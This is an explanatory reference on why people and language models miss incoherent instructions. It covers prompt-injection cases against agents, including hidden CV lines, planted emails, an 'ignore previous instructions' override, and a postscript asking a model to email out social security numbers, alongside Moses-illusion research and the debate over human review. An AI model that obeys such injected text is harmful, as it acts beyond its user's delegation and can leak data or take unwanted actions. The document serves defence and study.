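# What humans catch and machines miss in detecting incoherent instructions

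## Background: incoherent instructions, prompt injection and the case for human review

An incoherent instruction rests on a false premise, contradicts another instruction, or does not fit the task, the author or the place where it appears. People encounter such instructions in trick questions, muddled work emails and scams. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also receive them, sometimes from attackers.

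A well-known example from psychology is the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" According to *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, a recent study of the effect, most people answer "two" and never notice that the Ark was Noah's. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) give the example of a drive-through customer who orders a double cheeseburger and large fries, then tells the worker to "ignore previous instructions and give me the contents of the cash drawer". They write that the worker would refuse, whereas language models comply.

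People miss the wrong name but balk at the customer's demand. The name "Moses" is a semantic anomaly, a word or statement that cannot be right given its meaning and what people know about the world. More specifically, it is an impostor word, a wrong word in place of the right one. Someone who knows the Bible story and still answers "two" has fallen for a semantic illusion, apparently because Moses and Noah have so much in common. The customer's demand contains no wrong word, but it has a contextual inconsistency, which is a conflict between one part of a text and another, or between a text and the situation in which it appears.

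### Three kinds of incoherent instruction

A false premise is something untrue or meaningless that a question or instruction takes for granted. For example, "Write a page on how Moses built the Ark" assumes that Moses built the Ark, but in the biblical story Noah did. Nobody can carry out this instruction as written, although it is easy to write a page that looks like an answer.

Two instructions contradict each other when a model cannot follow both. In an example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer tells a chatbot to tutor maths without giving away answers, and a student then asks it for just the answer to an equation. Each request is reasonable on its own, so the chatbot needs a rule about whose instruction takes priority.

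Misfit covers instructions that are clear and possible to follow but do not belong. An instruction may not fit the task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the AI, following an email planted in the inbox, sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. An instruction may also not fit its supposed author, as when a page on a company's internal wiki, apparently from the IT department, tells staff to switch off two-factor authentication. Or it may not fit the place where it appears. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) reports giving two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five printed questions and a sixth that was invisible on the page but present in the file's text. Both assistants solved the sixth question, even though they had noticed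 something odd about the document.

These kinds overlap. The demand for the cash drawer doesn't fit the task of taking orders, and because it includes the words "ignore previous instructions", it also conflicts with everything the restaurant has told its staff.

### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. After a user gives it a task, the model calls a tool, reads the text the tool returns (such as a web page or the contents of an inbox), and then chooses its next action. This cycle may repeat many times without further input from the user.

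Prompt injection means placing instructions, called injected instructions, in material a model reads so that the model does something its user did not ask for. David C describes an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the system fetches and reads the CV.

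Some writers, including Schneier and Raghavan, also use "prompt injection" for prompts that users write themselves to get round a chatbot's restrictions. The narrower sense matters for human review because the user is then the victim and has a reason to look out for the attack. The drive-through comparison still works if the restaurant stands for the user, the worker for the agent, and the customer for whoever wrote the email or web page.

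A user's request differs from text the agent reads in its authority, which has little to do with wording. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product, then the user's. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, so a model should treat any instructions in them as information about that material. In one example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. A postscript to the article contains instructions to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and send any matches to an outside address. The model should write the summary, point out the postscript and ask whether the user meant to include those instructions in the request.

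The rule has exceptions, since users often want an agent to follow instructions it reads. A programmer who asks for a new feature normally expects the agent to follow the project's README file. What the user has authorised the agent to do is called the delegation, and a few words can change it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, compare a user who asks an email assistant to summarise pending legal messages with one who asks it to reply and confirm receipt of finished contracts. Only the second user has authorised the assistant to answer an email that requests an acknowledgement. An attacker can also invent a context that makes an injected instruction seem legitimate.

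This boundary is hard to maintain in language models because nothing in their design enforces it. A conventional database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the fetched document as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. David C explains that training and special markings can therefore only add the distinction on top of a system that lacks it.

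*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, describes how researchers measure the problem. They give an agent a legitimate task, plant an attack in data it will read while doing that task, and count how often it completes the attacker's task. Against an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack a team wrote specifically for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The measured success rate therefore depends heavily on the effort put into the attack. Newer models have replaced that one, so these figures are weak evidence of current rates.

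Criminals have since taken up the method. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) that it had not yet seen attackers adopt it widely. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that by October 2026 the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails that targeted both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant, using hidden instructions for the assistant.

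### Forms of human review

Human review means that a person watches an agent, approves its actions or checks its output, and can stop it. Its forms differ mainly in when the review happens.

With an approval prompt, the agent asks a person to confirm an action before taking it. OpenAI's agents do this before steps such as completing a purchase or sending an email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends mandatory human approval for a longer list of actions, including payments, data exports, changes to access rights and anything destructive.

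Live watching requires the user's constant attention. On sensitive sites such as a bank's, ChatGPT's agent has a "Watch Mode" that makes the user keep the browser tab open and pauses if the user moves away. OpenAI compares this to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. When OpenAI launched Atlas, its browser with a built-in agent, the programmer Simon Willison complained in remarks quoted by Fortune (2025) that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully "at all times".

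A person can also check the finished work, or the logs of what the agent did, afterwards. David C advises organisations to record enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs and outputs. He adds that an attacker will probably need several tries, so failed attempts in the log may give early warning. Checking afterwards can stop a bad document from going out or get a bad change reversed, but it can't undo a disclosure, such as a bank statement the agent has already emailed to a stranger.

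Measuring how well any of these arrangements works requires two numbers. The catch rate is the share of real anomalies that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 emails, of which 20 contain an injected instruction, and a reviewer flags 15 of those 20 along with 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The catch rate is 15/20, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 49/980, or 5%. Yet 49 of the 64 flagged emails are harmless, so more than three-quarters of the warnings are mistaken. A reviewer who flagged everything would have a catch rate of 100% but be of no use, so the catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The same two numbers apply to a detector, an automatic system that flags or blocks suspected injected instructions or the actions they cause.

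### Schneier and Raghavan's argument

In their January 2026 essay, security writer Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan ask what keeps even an overworked fast-food worker from handing over the money, and whether AI could have the same safeguard.

Their answer is context, which people read in several layers: what they see and hear (perceptual), who is asking (relational), and what is proper in a given role or situation (normative). People weigh these layers against each other. For example, a worker may put the norm above the perception and keep to the rules although a customer is shouting, or put the relationship above the norm and carry out a superior's order while believing it breaks the rules. These judgements draw on instinct, long experience of whom to trust, and workplace training in procedures and in when to call a manager.

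People also have what Schneier and Raghavan call an "interruption reflex". When something feels off, they stop to think instead of continuing the task automatically. They can do this without knowing what is wrong. A puzzled worker can say that she will ask her boss.

The essay acknowledges that people can be fooled. Confidence tricksters succeed by slowly changing the victim's idea of the situation until a harmful request seems normal. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man telephoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer and, over long calls, persuaded managers to strip-search their own employees. Reports of more than 70 such calls came from 30 US states. Schneier and Raghavan still hold that most people can recognize a scam most of the time.

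They argue that language models lack these defences. A model reduces the layers of context to similarity between pieces of text. Its training favours answering over admitting ignorance, and pleasing the user over refusing, so where a worker would consult the boss, the model "will just make the call". They conclude that current models are far more gullible than people and fall for flattery or false urgency that would not fool a child. They do not claim to know how much of this is inherent in the technology, but they attribute the overconfidence to choices in training and the missing reflex to poor engineering. For the drive-through, they propose a narrow system that handles food orders and passes everything else to a manager.

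### From the drive-through to human review

That manager is as close as the essay comes to recommending human review. But if people notice what models miss, it is a short step to the thought that a person should look over an agent's shoulder. The extension is this reference's reconstruction, not an argument that Schneier and Raghavan make. It needs five premises:

1. People notice when something does not fit.
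2. Language models notice less.
3. Injected instructions do not fit their setting.
4. A person reviewing an agent sees the misfit and acts on it.
5. What the reviewer stops would otherwise have got through.

If all five premises hold, a human reviewer makes an agent safer against prompt injection. The essay asserts that people notice misfits and that models are worse at it. Its cash-drawer example suggests that injected instructions stand out, though the essay does not argue that they generally do. The remaining premises are not in the essay, but the argument needs them because the worker at the window hears the demand in the customer's own words, while a reviewer may see only the action the agent proposes and not the hidden line that prompted it.

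A reviewer can also register an anomaly without reporting it. To register an anomaly is to respond to it internally, for example with lower confidence, and to report it is to say so or act on it. A reviewer has to report the anomaly to stop the instruction.

The last premise is that human review adds value only by stopping attacks that the rest of the system would miss. Suppose attackers plant 100 injected instructions, and the model's training and a detector together stop 90. If a reviewer looks at all 100 cases and catches 50, but 45 of those were among the 90 that would have failed anyway, the reviewer has prevented five attacks. The added value of review is the harm those five attacks would have caused, less the time, delay and false alarms that review involves.

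Companies already ask users to review what agents do. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises users to check the details whenever an agent asks for confirmation, making sure that the action looks correct and that they are comfortable with any information it will share. OpenAI says its safety tips may not prevent every prompt injection but make it harder for attackers to succeed. The value of human review is therefore a practical question for anyone who gives an agent access to an email account, and it comes up each time the agent asks for confirmation.

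## Why people overlook a wrong word: the Moses illusion

The first premise, that people notice when something does not fit, is easiest to test with a single sentence, because there is little to read and an experimenter can change only one word. Psychologists have run such tests since 1981, mostly with trivia questions, and participants missed far more wrong words than one would expect from the drive-through example.

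### Erickson and Mattson's experiments

Erickson and Mattson first described the effect in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). They warned participants that some questions might be faulty and have no answer. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (2008), Song and Schwarz modelled their instructions on the original ones and included a sample question: "Why was President Gerald Ford forced to resign his office?" Nobody forced Ford to resign, so the right response is "can't say".

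*Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) tabulates the results of this research up to 2001. In their first experiment, Erickson and Mattson showed participants questions one at a time on a computer for five seconds each. Four questions contained an impostor word, including the Moses question and one about what swallowed Joshua in the biblical story, where the right name is Jonah. Erickson and Mattson excluded the answers of participants who didn't know the right name. Even so, people answered the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time. Four questions is a small sample, but later studies with dozens of questions have also found high miss rates, mostly between a quarter and a half.

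The second experiment turned the questions into statements with the name at the front, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark". Participants only had to judge each statement true or false. The miss rate fell, but they still accepted 26.5% of the false statements.

In their third experiment, Erickson and Mattson varied the name that replaced Noah. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, report that the illusion occurred with names such as Adam and Abraham but vanished with Nixon. The two summaries differ on how often people overlooked names like Adam and Abraham. Büttner's table gives roughly a third, while Speckmann and Unkelbach give 52.3%, which may be a mistake, since it is also the figure for the first experiment.

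The contrast between Moses and Nixon is more informative than either rate because the rest of the sentence, the task and the fact that exposes the error are the same in both cases. Readers must therefore compare the name with what they know, at least roughly, or they would miss Nixon too.

### Rival explanations

People often miss a wrong word even when they know the correct fact. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 200 people online 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, and then asked an open question about each key fact, such as which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark. Participants knew the fact 73% of the time. Excluding answers from participants who didn't know the relevant fact lowered the miss rate only from 54% to 52%.

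This kind of check probably excludes too many people. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* points out that participants are tired by the time they take it. They have also just read a series of false questions, and Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that overlooking such errors harms later memory for the facts. Some people who fail the check may therefore have known the answer when they started.

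A second possibility is that people notice "Moses", assume the questioner meant Noah, and politely answer the intended question, as listeners often do in conversation. Reder and Kusbit (1991) tested this with two sets of instructions. The "literal" group had to answer "can't say" to any faulty question, while the "gist" group had to ignore small errors and give the answer the questioner was after. If people normally notice the error and then ignore it, the literal task should be easier, because it omits the second step. But the gist task was easier. People answered faster and, in Büttner's table, got 76% right under gist instructions, against 42% to 62% under literal ones. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, add that the illusion also appears when people judge whether statements are true, a task in which politeness should play no part.

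Speckmann and Unkelbach challenged the same explanation by offering the correct response on every question. In their first experiment, 98 students could choose "can't say" for any of the 40 questions, but they still gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the faulty ones. They chose "can't say" for 39% of the faulty questions (in effect, the catch rate) and 11% of the sound ones (the false-alarm rate). When the option was reworded more clearly as "This question can't be answered in this form", the online participants caught about a third of the faulty questions and wrongly rejected about 2% of the sound ones. People tend to avoid "none of the above" options, which may have inflated the illusion a little, but Speckmann and Unkelbach doubt that this explains all of it.

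Some evidence points the other way. Speckmann and Unkelbach mention an experiment by Lee, Kim and Schwarz (2015) in which a fishy smell, which English speakers associate with suspicion, reduced the illusion. Suspicious people may well read more critically, but that doesn't show that the people who answered "two" had noticed that Moses was the wrong name and answered anyway.

People who miss the error still read the name. Reder and Kusbit showed questions one word at a time and measured how long participants spent on each word. Someone who failed to take in "Moses" should have spent less time on it. But Kamas and colleagues report that, if anything, participants spent longer on the wrong name when they missed the error than when they caught it.

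The remaining explanation is that people may know that Noah built the Ark but not recall it in time. To test this, Reder and Kusbit had some participants study the relevant facts just before the test. These participants answered faster and knew more of the answers, but they were no better at noticing wrong words, so people can have a fact fresh in mind and still not use it to check the question. In two of the experiments combined, they missed 31% of the faulty questions about facts they had studied and 35% of those about facts they had not, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

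### How partial matching works

Reder and Kusbit concluded that the fault lies in the comparison between the question and memory. People accept a partial match. On the Ark question, the process would run as follows:

1. The reader takes in the words, which bring to mind concepts such as animals, an ark and Moses.
2. Together these concepts point to a stored story, in which Noah takes two animals of each kind onto the Ark.
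3. The reader compares the terms of the question with the story, checking only whether they overlap enough. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God, and those commands had to do with water. The overlap is large enough to pass.
4. With the story accepted as a match, the reader takes the missing detail from it and answers "two".

If the name is Nixon, the third step fails, because a modern politician has almost nothing in common with Noah. In a passage that Song and Schwarz quote, Park and Reder later divided the checking into a first pass that flags a possible mismatch and a second that inspects it carefully. Readers flag "Nixon" on the first pass but not "Moses", so they never inspect "Moses" carefully enough to notice the error.

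This tolerance is useful in ordinary life. Kamas and colleagues observe that people seldom ask for information in the words in which someone else learned it, and that acquaintances never look exactly the same from one day to the next. Memory would fail constantly if it required perfect matches, but accepting loose matches also lets some wrong ones through.

Kamas and colleagues also tested whether readers compare whole words or the features that make up their meaning. Before some of the faulty questions, they asked another question about either something the wrong name shares with the right one ("What religions study the story of Moses?") or something peculiar to the wrong name ("What sea did Moses part?"). In Büttner's table, participants missed 30% of the wrong names after a question about a difference, 41% after a question about a similarity and 42% after an irrelevant question. Thinking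 about the parting of the sea apparently made Moses a worse fit for the Ark, which supports the idea that readers compare features.

The same paper makes an important point about measurement. A person may catch more impostors by getting better at telling faulty questions from sound ones, or merely by becoming readier to call any question faulty. Earlier studies had often looked only at faulty questions and couldn't distinguish the two. Kamas and colleagues recorded false alarms as well:

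| Condition | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions and watch for errors | 40% | 5% |
| Only watch for errors | 62% | 11% |
| Ordinary print, first run | 48% | 4% |
| Key word in capitals, first run | 62% | 9% |
| Ordinary print, second run | 53% | 4% |
| Key word in capitals, second run | 66% | 6% |

The first two rows come closest to a reviewer's situation, because one group only had to look for errors. It caught a much higher share of them than the second group, which also had to answer the questions. But part of that gap arises because the second group could also answer "don't know". The two groups treated nearly the same share of faulty questions as sound, 38% in the first group and 37% in the second.

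To separate skill from caution, Kamas and colleagues used both rates to calculate a sensitivity score, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. People who only watched scored 0.83 and the rest scored 0.79, a difference that was not statistically significant. They concluded that the simpler task had made people more willing to call a question faulty but no better at recognising faulty ones. That conclusion is a little strong, because an experiment with 26 people in each group could easily have missed a small real improvement. Capitals produced a gain of about the same size, and it was significant in an experiment where each participant saw both kinds of print.

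Averaged over both runs, participants missed 25% of the errors even when capitals, as in "MOSES", made it fairly obvious where to look. They missed 34% in ordinary print.

### Similar sounds and good-enough reading

Partial matching explains why names with similar meanings get past a reader. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) proposed a theory that also covers names that sound alike. They asked people questions such as what famous line Louis Armstrong uttered when he first set foot on the moon. People usually accepted the question as valid, although they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician and Neil Armstrong was the astronaut. The researchers ruled out mishearing as the cause.

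Shafto and MacKay also predicted that an impostor similar in both meaning and sound would fool people most often, and called the result the mega-Moses illusion. In their second experiment, as Büttner tabulates it, people responded correctly to 91% of questions with unrelated names, 70% of ordinary Moses questions and 51% of mega-Moses questions. The experiments didn't check that each person knew the facts. Büttner also objects that "Armstrong" on its own is the right surname for a question about the moon landing. The illusion may therefore come from another partial match, on the name itself, and not from sound.

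"Good-enough" theories of comprehension apply a similar idea to language as a whole. They hold that readers usually build a quick, shallow interpretation that is enough for their purpose. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* describes a version in which quick rules of thumb and a slower, more exact analysis run side by side. The quick process often finishes first, and the reader uses its result.

The theory also covers sentences that contain no wrong word. Cong and Rayz, in *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans*, discuss the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to say what it compares. They surveyed 24 English speakers using sentences such as "More Brazilians made sandwiches than the Americans did" and asked who had made fewer sandwiches. Participants often chose the option that most resembled the words just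 before "did", whether or not the sentence made sense.

A competing theory, rational inference, holds that readers reconstruct what the writer probably meant, allowing for likely mistakes. A reader might treat "Moses" as a slip for "Noah", for example. Cong and Rayz describe this reconstruction as taking extra effort, but Reder and Kusbit found that gist answers came faster, which counts against the theory. Their finding is weaker evidence against a quick, unconscious correction. Cong and Rayz also suggest that people use both strategies, depending on the task. The two theories lead to much the same outcome for someone who relies on a reader to report errors, because in both cases the reader proceeds without mentioning the error.

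### What makes a wrong word easier or harder to notice

The similarity between the wrong word and the right one has the most consistent effect. In a Dutch study by van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990), people missed 29% of closely related impostors and 16% of less related ones, according to Büttner. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997), also working in Dutch, found that people missed about 25% and 10% when judging statements. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* lists strong and weak impostors for 20 questions. The question about who found Cinderella's glass slipper can name Snow White, a strong impostor because she belongs to the same sort of tale, or Pocahontas, a weak one.

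Experimenters can also create some of this relatedness through training. Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) had participants learn word pairs that linked an idea from the sentence to the impostor. After this training, the miss rate rose from 17% to 32% for weakly related impostors and from 30% to 44% for strongly related ones. The training made weakly related impostors about as hard to spot as strongly related ones had been without it.

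Readers are more likely to miss a false claim when the grammar presents it as background than when it is the point of the sentence. Brédart and Modolo (1988) compared two French constructions, equivalent to "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind" and "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took". Büttner gives miss rates of 9.2% for the first and 34.1% for the second. Kamas and colleagues object that the study had no matching true statements ("It was Noah who..."), so participants may just have become more inclined to reject anything in that form. Baker and Wagner (1987) found a related effect in short paragraphs. Readers asked to underline false information caught 80% of it when it was in a main clause and 69% when it was in a subordinate clause.

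Barton and Sanford (1993) examined how an error's fit with the scenario affects whether people notice it. They used a question like "Suppose there was an aircrash with many survivors. Where should they be buried?" Survivors are alive, so nobody should bury them. When the question concerned a plane crash, between 26% and 46% of people noticed the problem, depending on the phrasing. When it concerned a bicycle crash, 73% to 93% did. People expect deaths in a plane crash, so burial fits the scenario and they more readily accept the rest of the question. They don't associate bicycle crashes with burials, so the word "buried" stands out.

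When the question referred to the "injured" or "wounded", only 17.5% of people objected, compared with 60% for "survivors". Injured people are alive too, but the word implies this without drawing attention to it. Barton and Sanford also asked where to bury "the surviving dead", and only 23% noticed the contradiction. Büttner explains that "dead" fits burial perfectly. Whether people notice an error therefore seems to depend less on how absurd the phrase is than on whether part of it suits the situation.

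Readers also need spare mental capacity. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* reports that people fall for the illusion more often when they do a second mental task at the same time, and that people with greater working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a few seconds) detect more impostors. However, in the paper's own experiments, some people avoided the illusion even under time pressure and memory load. Hannon and Daneman (2001) also measured how well people could draw on stored knowledge. According to Büttner, this ability better predicted whether someone would detect a closely related impostor, while working memory mattered more when the rest of the sentence strongly suggested the usual answer.

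Knowing a subject well helps to some extent. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, examined whether people still overlook errors in their own field. They give the example of readers who miss the error when the Atlantic is called the largest ocean, but later show they know it is the Pacific. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's summary, experts were less prone to the illusion. Experts gain their knowledge through long familiarity, which may explain why it helps when a few minutes of studying the facts did not.

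Song and Schwarz tried a simpler method, a font that is hard to read. They gave 32 students the Moses question in either plain black Arial or grey Brush Script, which imitates handwriting. In the easy font, 15 of 17 students (88%) missed the error and answered "two", compared with 8 of 15 (53%) in the hard font. Their explanation is that easily read text feels familiar, so people trust the first answer that comes to mind. The hard font also reduced correct answers, from 88% to 53%, on a sound question about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. In a second experiment, with 60 students and the Joshua question, misses fell from 47% to 23% in the hard font, with no statistically significant drop in correct answers to the sound question.

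Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, repeated the first experiment online with 52 people and a plan registered in advance. Again, fewer people answered "two" in the hard font (69%) than in the easy one (92%). Kwon (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Song & Schwartz (2008, Social Cognition)*, reanalyzed the same data, counting any reply that showed awareness of the error, such as a remark that Moses didn't build the Ark. By that count, 1 of 25 people noticed the error in the easy font and 7 of 26 in the hard font. Unlike in the first experiment, people did not do worse in the hard font on the question that contained no error.

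This replication succeeded, but it was small and used only one faulty question. Related research also gives reason for caution. In one study, hard-to-read type seemed to help people solve maths problems with a tempting wrong answer, but *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015) pooled that study with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. The font effect on the Moses question may be real, but even in the favourable results, most people who read the hard-to-read font answered "two".

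In *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser (2025) ran three studies in which some questions contained a typo or a missing word as well as a semantic error. The added mistake seemed to distract people from the semantic error. Awkward print may make readers more alert, but Hsu and Kaiser found no clear sign that noticing a typo or missing word made readers process the meaning more deeply. Readers who have found one mistake may feel they have finished checking, although the results don't establish that this is the reason.

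### Whether people can simply try harder

Participants in a psychology experiment have little reason to care whether they answer correctly, so Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some of them for correct answers. In two laboratory experiments with a total of 613 students, one group earned 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so a perfect score was worth €12. A second group could earn or lose half as much per answer, and a third received only a fixed fee. Answering "don't know" neither earned nor lost money.

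In the first of these experiments, the average number of "Moses" answers fell from 9.6 out of 20 without incentives to 8.1 with the higher incentives. In the second, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. Across both experiments, the miss rate fell from 45% to 39%, but the total number of correct answers did not change. Participants with money at stake chose "don't know" more often, which suggests that they were avoiding risk rather than noticing more errors. Speckmann and Unkelbach calculate that they paid people an average of about €4 for one fewer "Moses" answer.

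Twelve euros may be too little to make people concentrate. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) offered stakes worth more than a month's income on tasks that produce other well-known errors of judgement. People took 40% longer to answer but did little or no better. The study did not include the Moses question, so it supports Speckmann and Unkelbach only indirectly.

Instructions may help people catch wrong words more than money does. Van Jaarsveld and colleagues asked people to decide whether questions were accurately phrased and varied how strongly they stressed accuracy over speed. Büttner reports that participants missed 33% of the faulty questions with a balanced instruction. When the instruction stressed accuracy, they still missed 18%, although they knew exactly what to look for and had reason to take their time. Her table gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment,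 so part of the difference could again be a greater readiness to object.

### From trivia questions to a reviewer

Partial matching predicts that someone reviewing an agent's actions will notice those that clearly don't fit the task but overlook those that almost fit. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a building firm. If the agent proposes to email the user's medical records to a stranger, the user should object, because nothing about that action overlaps with the task. If it proposes to pay a firm with almost the same name, the user may approve the payment despite knowing the right name, because the action still involves an invoice, a builder and a plausible amount.

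A misfit is gross in this sense when it is unrelated to the situation, regardless of how harmful or illogical it is. A request for bank details could be as dangerous during a payment as during a search for recipes, but the experiments on burying survivors suggest that people would be less likely to notice it during the payment.

All of this is inferred from experiments with trivia questions, in which nobody was supervising software. A reviewer has some advantages over the participants. Most of them answered from memory within seconds, while a reviewer can reread a proposed action, look up an account number and compare both with a request made a few minutes earlier. Users also know their own affairs well, and expertise helps. But participants had usually been told that some questions would be faulty, and in several studies half the questions were, whereas a reviewer may approve hundreds of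 harmless actions before meeting a bad one.

The reviewer may also face an attacker who chooses the wrong word deliberately. Van Oostendorp and Kok made an ill-fitting name harder to spot with only a short word-learning task. An attacker might achieve something similar by mentioning a false supplier in several ordinary-looking emails before asking for payment, although the experiment tested single sentences, not correspondence.

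## How language models handle false and nonsensical questions

The second premise of the case for human review is that language models notice less than people do. Single questions are a good first test of this premise because researchers can ask people and models the same ones. Few researchers have done so, however, and most of the evidence comes from tests of models alone.

### Trick questions for people and models

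Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, gave 50 semantic illusions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. Models could have learned the right reply to the well-known Moses question from their training text, so the researchers hired freelancers, who didn't know the hypothesis, to write new questions. One asked where on their bodies whales have their gills. Another asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família, a church in Barcelona that the question described as "located in Madrid".

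The researchers classed an answer as correct if it pointed out the false assumption, intuitive if it accepted the assumption ("Antoni Gaudí"), and atypical otherwise. A model could also give the intuitive answer because it lacked the correct fact, not because it missed the error. So after each intuitive answer, they reset the model and asked it where the church is. If it got that wrong, they reclassified its first answer as atypical.

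The smallest models mostly gave atypical answers, because they couldn't follow the question or didn't know the facts. Larger models understood more of the questions but also gave more answers that were intuitive but wrong. GPT-3-davinci-003, the most capable model before ChatGPT, gave the intuitive answer to 72% of the questions and a correct one to 18%. ChatGPT-3.5 then answered 74% correctly, and ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly.

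In June 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues put the same questions to 500 people online, then excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help. Each remaining participant answered one semantic illusion, and 64% gave the intuitive answer. GPT-3-davinci-003 was therefore a little easier to fool than people, while ChatGPT-4 was much harder.

The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers describe checking only the models' knowledge. The 64% may include people who think whales have gills. Excluding such people barely changed the miss rate in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiment, so this probably doesn't explain much of the gap. A bigger weakness is that all 50 questions were faulty, so the study gives no false-alarm rate, and a model that objected to every question would have scored 100%.

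When the researchers added "Think carefully and check the question for invalid assumptions" to each question, GPT-3-davinci-003's correct answers rose from 18% to 54%. Showing it ten or more other illusions with their correct replies raised the figure to over 64%. The model evidently had information it wasn't using. But some of the gain may have come from a greater tendency to object, as Kamas and colleagues found when they asked people only to look for errors.

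ChatGPT also resembled people in missing more errors when the impostor word was close to the right one, such as "cat" for the cartoon dog Snoopy, than when it was more distant, such as "mouse". Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) found this in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* by presenting each test item 1,000 times to versions of ChatGPT from around the start of 2023. Vicuna, a smaller open model, showed no such pattern. The similarity between ChatGPT and people suggests that an impostor chosen to fool a person may also have a better chance of fooling a model, though it doesn't prove that the two make these errors for the same reason.

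### When probabilities and answers diverge

Researchers can also study a model without asking it questions, by measuring the probability it assigns to a sentence. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023) did this in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, using flawed sentences that people accept. One was "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which most people take as advice to treat every head injury. Its literal meaning is that people can ignore any head injury, however trivial, just as "no fish is too small to be eaten" means that people can eat even the smallest fish.

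The researchers used two measures. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it in its context, so with logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. Perplexity covers the whole sentence:

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal of the words)

Lower values mean that the model assigns the text a higher probability. If a model is affected by the same illusion as humans, the head-injury sentence should score lower than a plainly bad one, such as "Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored".

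Zhang and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 32 sets of sentences for each of three illusions, and no model showed the human pattern throughout. On the head-injury sentences, only RoBERTa and GPT-3 showed it, and only in the surprisal of the last word. On comparisons like "More people have been to Russia than I have", only BERT and RoBERTa showed it, and only in perplexity. On the third illusion, a grammatical one involving a misplaced "ever", all four models showed it in surprisal but none did in perplexity. The researchers could not explain why the two measures gave different results.

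A model can avoid an illusion without understanding the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues changed the ending to "too trivial to not be...", all four models preferred the versions that made no sense. They may have avoided the head-injury illusion because they couldn't follow the sentence well enough to be misled, which is also why OpenAI's smallest models seldom gave the intuitive answer to trick questions.

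The GPT-3 in this study was the same davinci-003 model that fell for 72% of the trick questions, but here it showed an illusion in only two of six tests. These results are compatible because a sentence's probability depends on its grammar and on how common its words and phrases are, as well as on whether it makes sense. The Moses question, for example, appears in many psychology papers, so a model might assign it a high probability and still reply that the Ark was Noah's. The reply, which is what matters to someone relying on the model, depends on what the model has learned to write after a question, and later training can change that. Zhang and colleagues call probabilities an indirect measure of comprehension and suggest asking models for paraphrases instead.

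Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, had 16 people and two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, rate 200 strange sentences from earlier research on a scale from 1 (nonsense) to 7 (makes sense). The people's ratings averaged nearly 4. Llama's most common rating was 1 and Phi's was 2, and both models gave lower ratings than the people did on all five groups of sentences.

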